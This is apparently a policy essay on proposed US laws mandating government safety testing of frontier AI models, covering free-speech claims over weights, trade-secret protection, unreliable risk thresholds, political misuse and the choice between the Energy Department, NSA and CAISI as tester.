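A developer might argue that publishing model weights is speech, and that banning publication until the government has tested the model is censorship in advance. Courts considered a similar claim in the 1990s, when the United States required licences to export encryption software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's source code was speech and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

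Other courts have treated software as partly speech and partly a tool, which leaves more room to regulate what it does. Weights are a long list of numbers that nobody reads, so the free-speech claim seems weaker for them than for source code, which programmers study. No appeals court appears to have decided whether weights are protected speech. A law would be safer if it required tests for specific abilities, such as breaking into computers, and had nothing to do with political views expressed in a model's output. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has another advantage, since its ban does not depend on the model's answers in the test.

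Trade secrets are a more practical problem. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department request everything a competitor would need to copy a model, but it has no terms on confidentiality, copying or the return of weights. Another federal law makes it a crime for officials to leak trade secrets, but that law would not deter foreign spies from stealing them.

The government can sometimes require companies to give up secrets in exchange for permission to sell a product. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed this for safety data on pesticides, but held that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed data after promising to keep them secret. A testing law should therefore explicitly promise to keep developers' data secret. It could also let developers keep their weights on their own premises, or in a secure enclave, whenever the testers could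 run their tests there.

### Weak tests and political pressure

Tests can miss abilities or overstate them, and a mandate would attach legal consequences to the errors. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is especially difficult to judge. Suppose a model brings $500 million in benefits a year and could cause $1 trillion in damage. If the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, the expected damage is $100 million and the model passes, but at 1 in 1,000 the expected damage is $1 billion and it fails. No existing test can tell whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

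That is a good reason not to write a pass mark into law, but Congress could still require developers to submit to tests and leave the methods to an agency that publishes and updates them. Mandatory testing would also produce data for improving those methods, since officials could compare results from the same test across every leading model.

Political misuse is harder to prevent. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill asks the Energy Department to measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include serious harm to civil liberties, competition and the job market. An official who disliked a developer could cite one of these harms to justify an investigation and ask for all the developer's training data. Congress could reduce the danger by limiting the programme to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

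The FRONTIER Act has better protections. A provisional emergency order lapses after 45 days at most, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The developer gets a hearing, and the Secretary has to justify the order. But the developer generally cannot go to court until the order becomes final, so a dispute as short as Anthropic's in June, which lasted 18 days, could easily end before a judge saw it. Congress could allow a judge to review a provisional order within a week, with a closed hearing for any classified evidence.

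### A civilian or a security agency?

Whoever runs a mandatory programme would have to test models using secret information. They would also have the rather different job of writing public rules, meeting deadlines, hearing appeals and defending decisions in court.

The NSA is strong at the first job for cyber risks, and Congress has backed its AI work by writing its AI Security Center into the 2025 defence bill. The agency is badly suited to the second job because it is used to working in secret and would be deciding which companies must give it powerful hacking tools.

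The Energy Department is a plausible choice to run the tests. According to a 2024 bill from Senator Joe Manchin's office, the department's 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and its nuclear weapons programme has both classified and unclassified computing. Because the department does both civilian science and weapons work, it could run open and secret tests side by side. But it would need the NSA's help with cyberattacks, and it has less experience than CAISI of dealing with AI developers.

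CAISI has the agreements and contacts, and it already publishes test results. But it is small, its leadership is unstable, and it belongs to a department that promotes American exports and wants American AI companies to succeed. The draft Great American AI Act would help with money and hiring. It would also create shared testbeds for NIST and the national laboratories, though the laboratories would normally charge for their time. Another option is a new body, such as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office proposed in a 2024 bill in Congress. A new office would start with fewer conflicts of interest, but it would take years to recruit the staff that existing agencies already have.

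It would probably be best for a civilian agency to hold the legal power and for security agencies to run the secret tests. A developer would submit its model to CAISSI, which would send it to NNSA for nuclear questions and NSA for hacking. Those agencies would report their findings by a fixed date and give the developer an unclassified version, and CAISSI would decide how to respond. This would be slower than letting NSA do everything, and CAISSI might defer to the specialists on technical points. But NSA could no longer obtain a model just by deciding that it needed testing, and a developer would know which agency's decision to challenge.

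Congress would need to give CAISI, the civilian agency, enough staff with security clearances to question the test results. Otherwise, the agency would be approving tests whose results it could not read.
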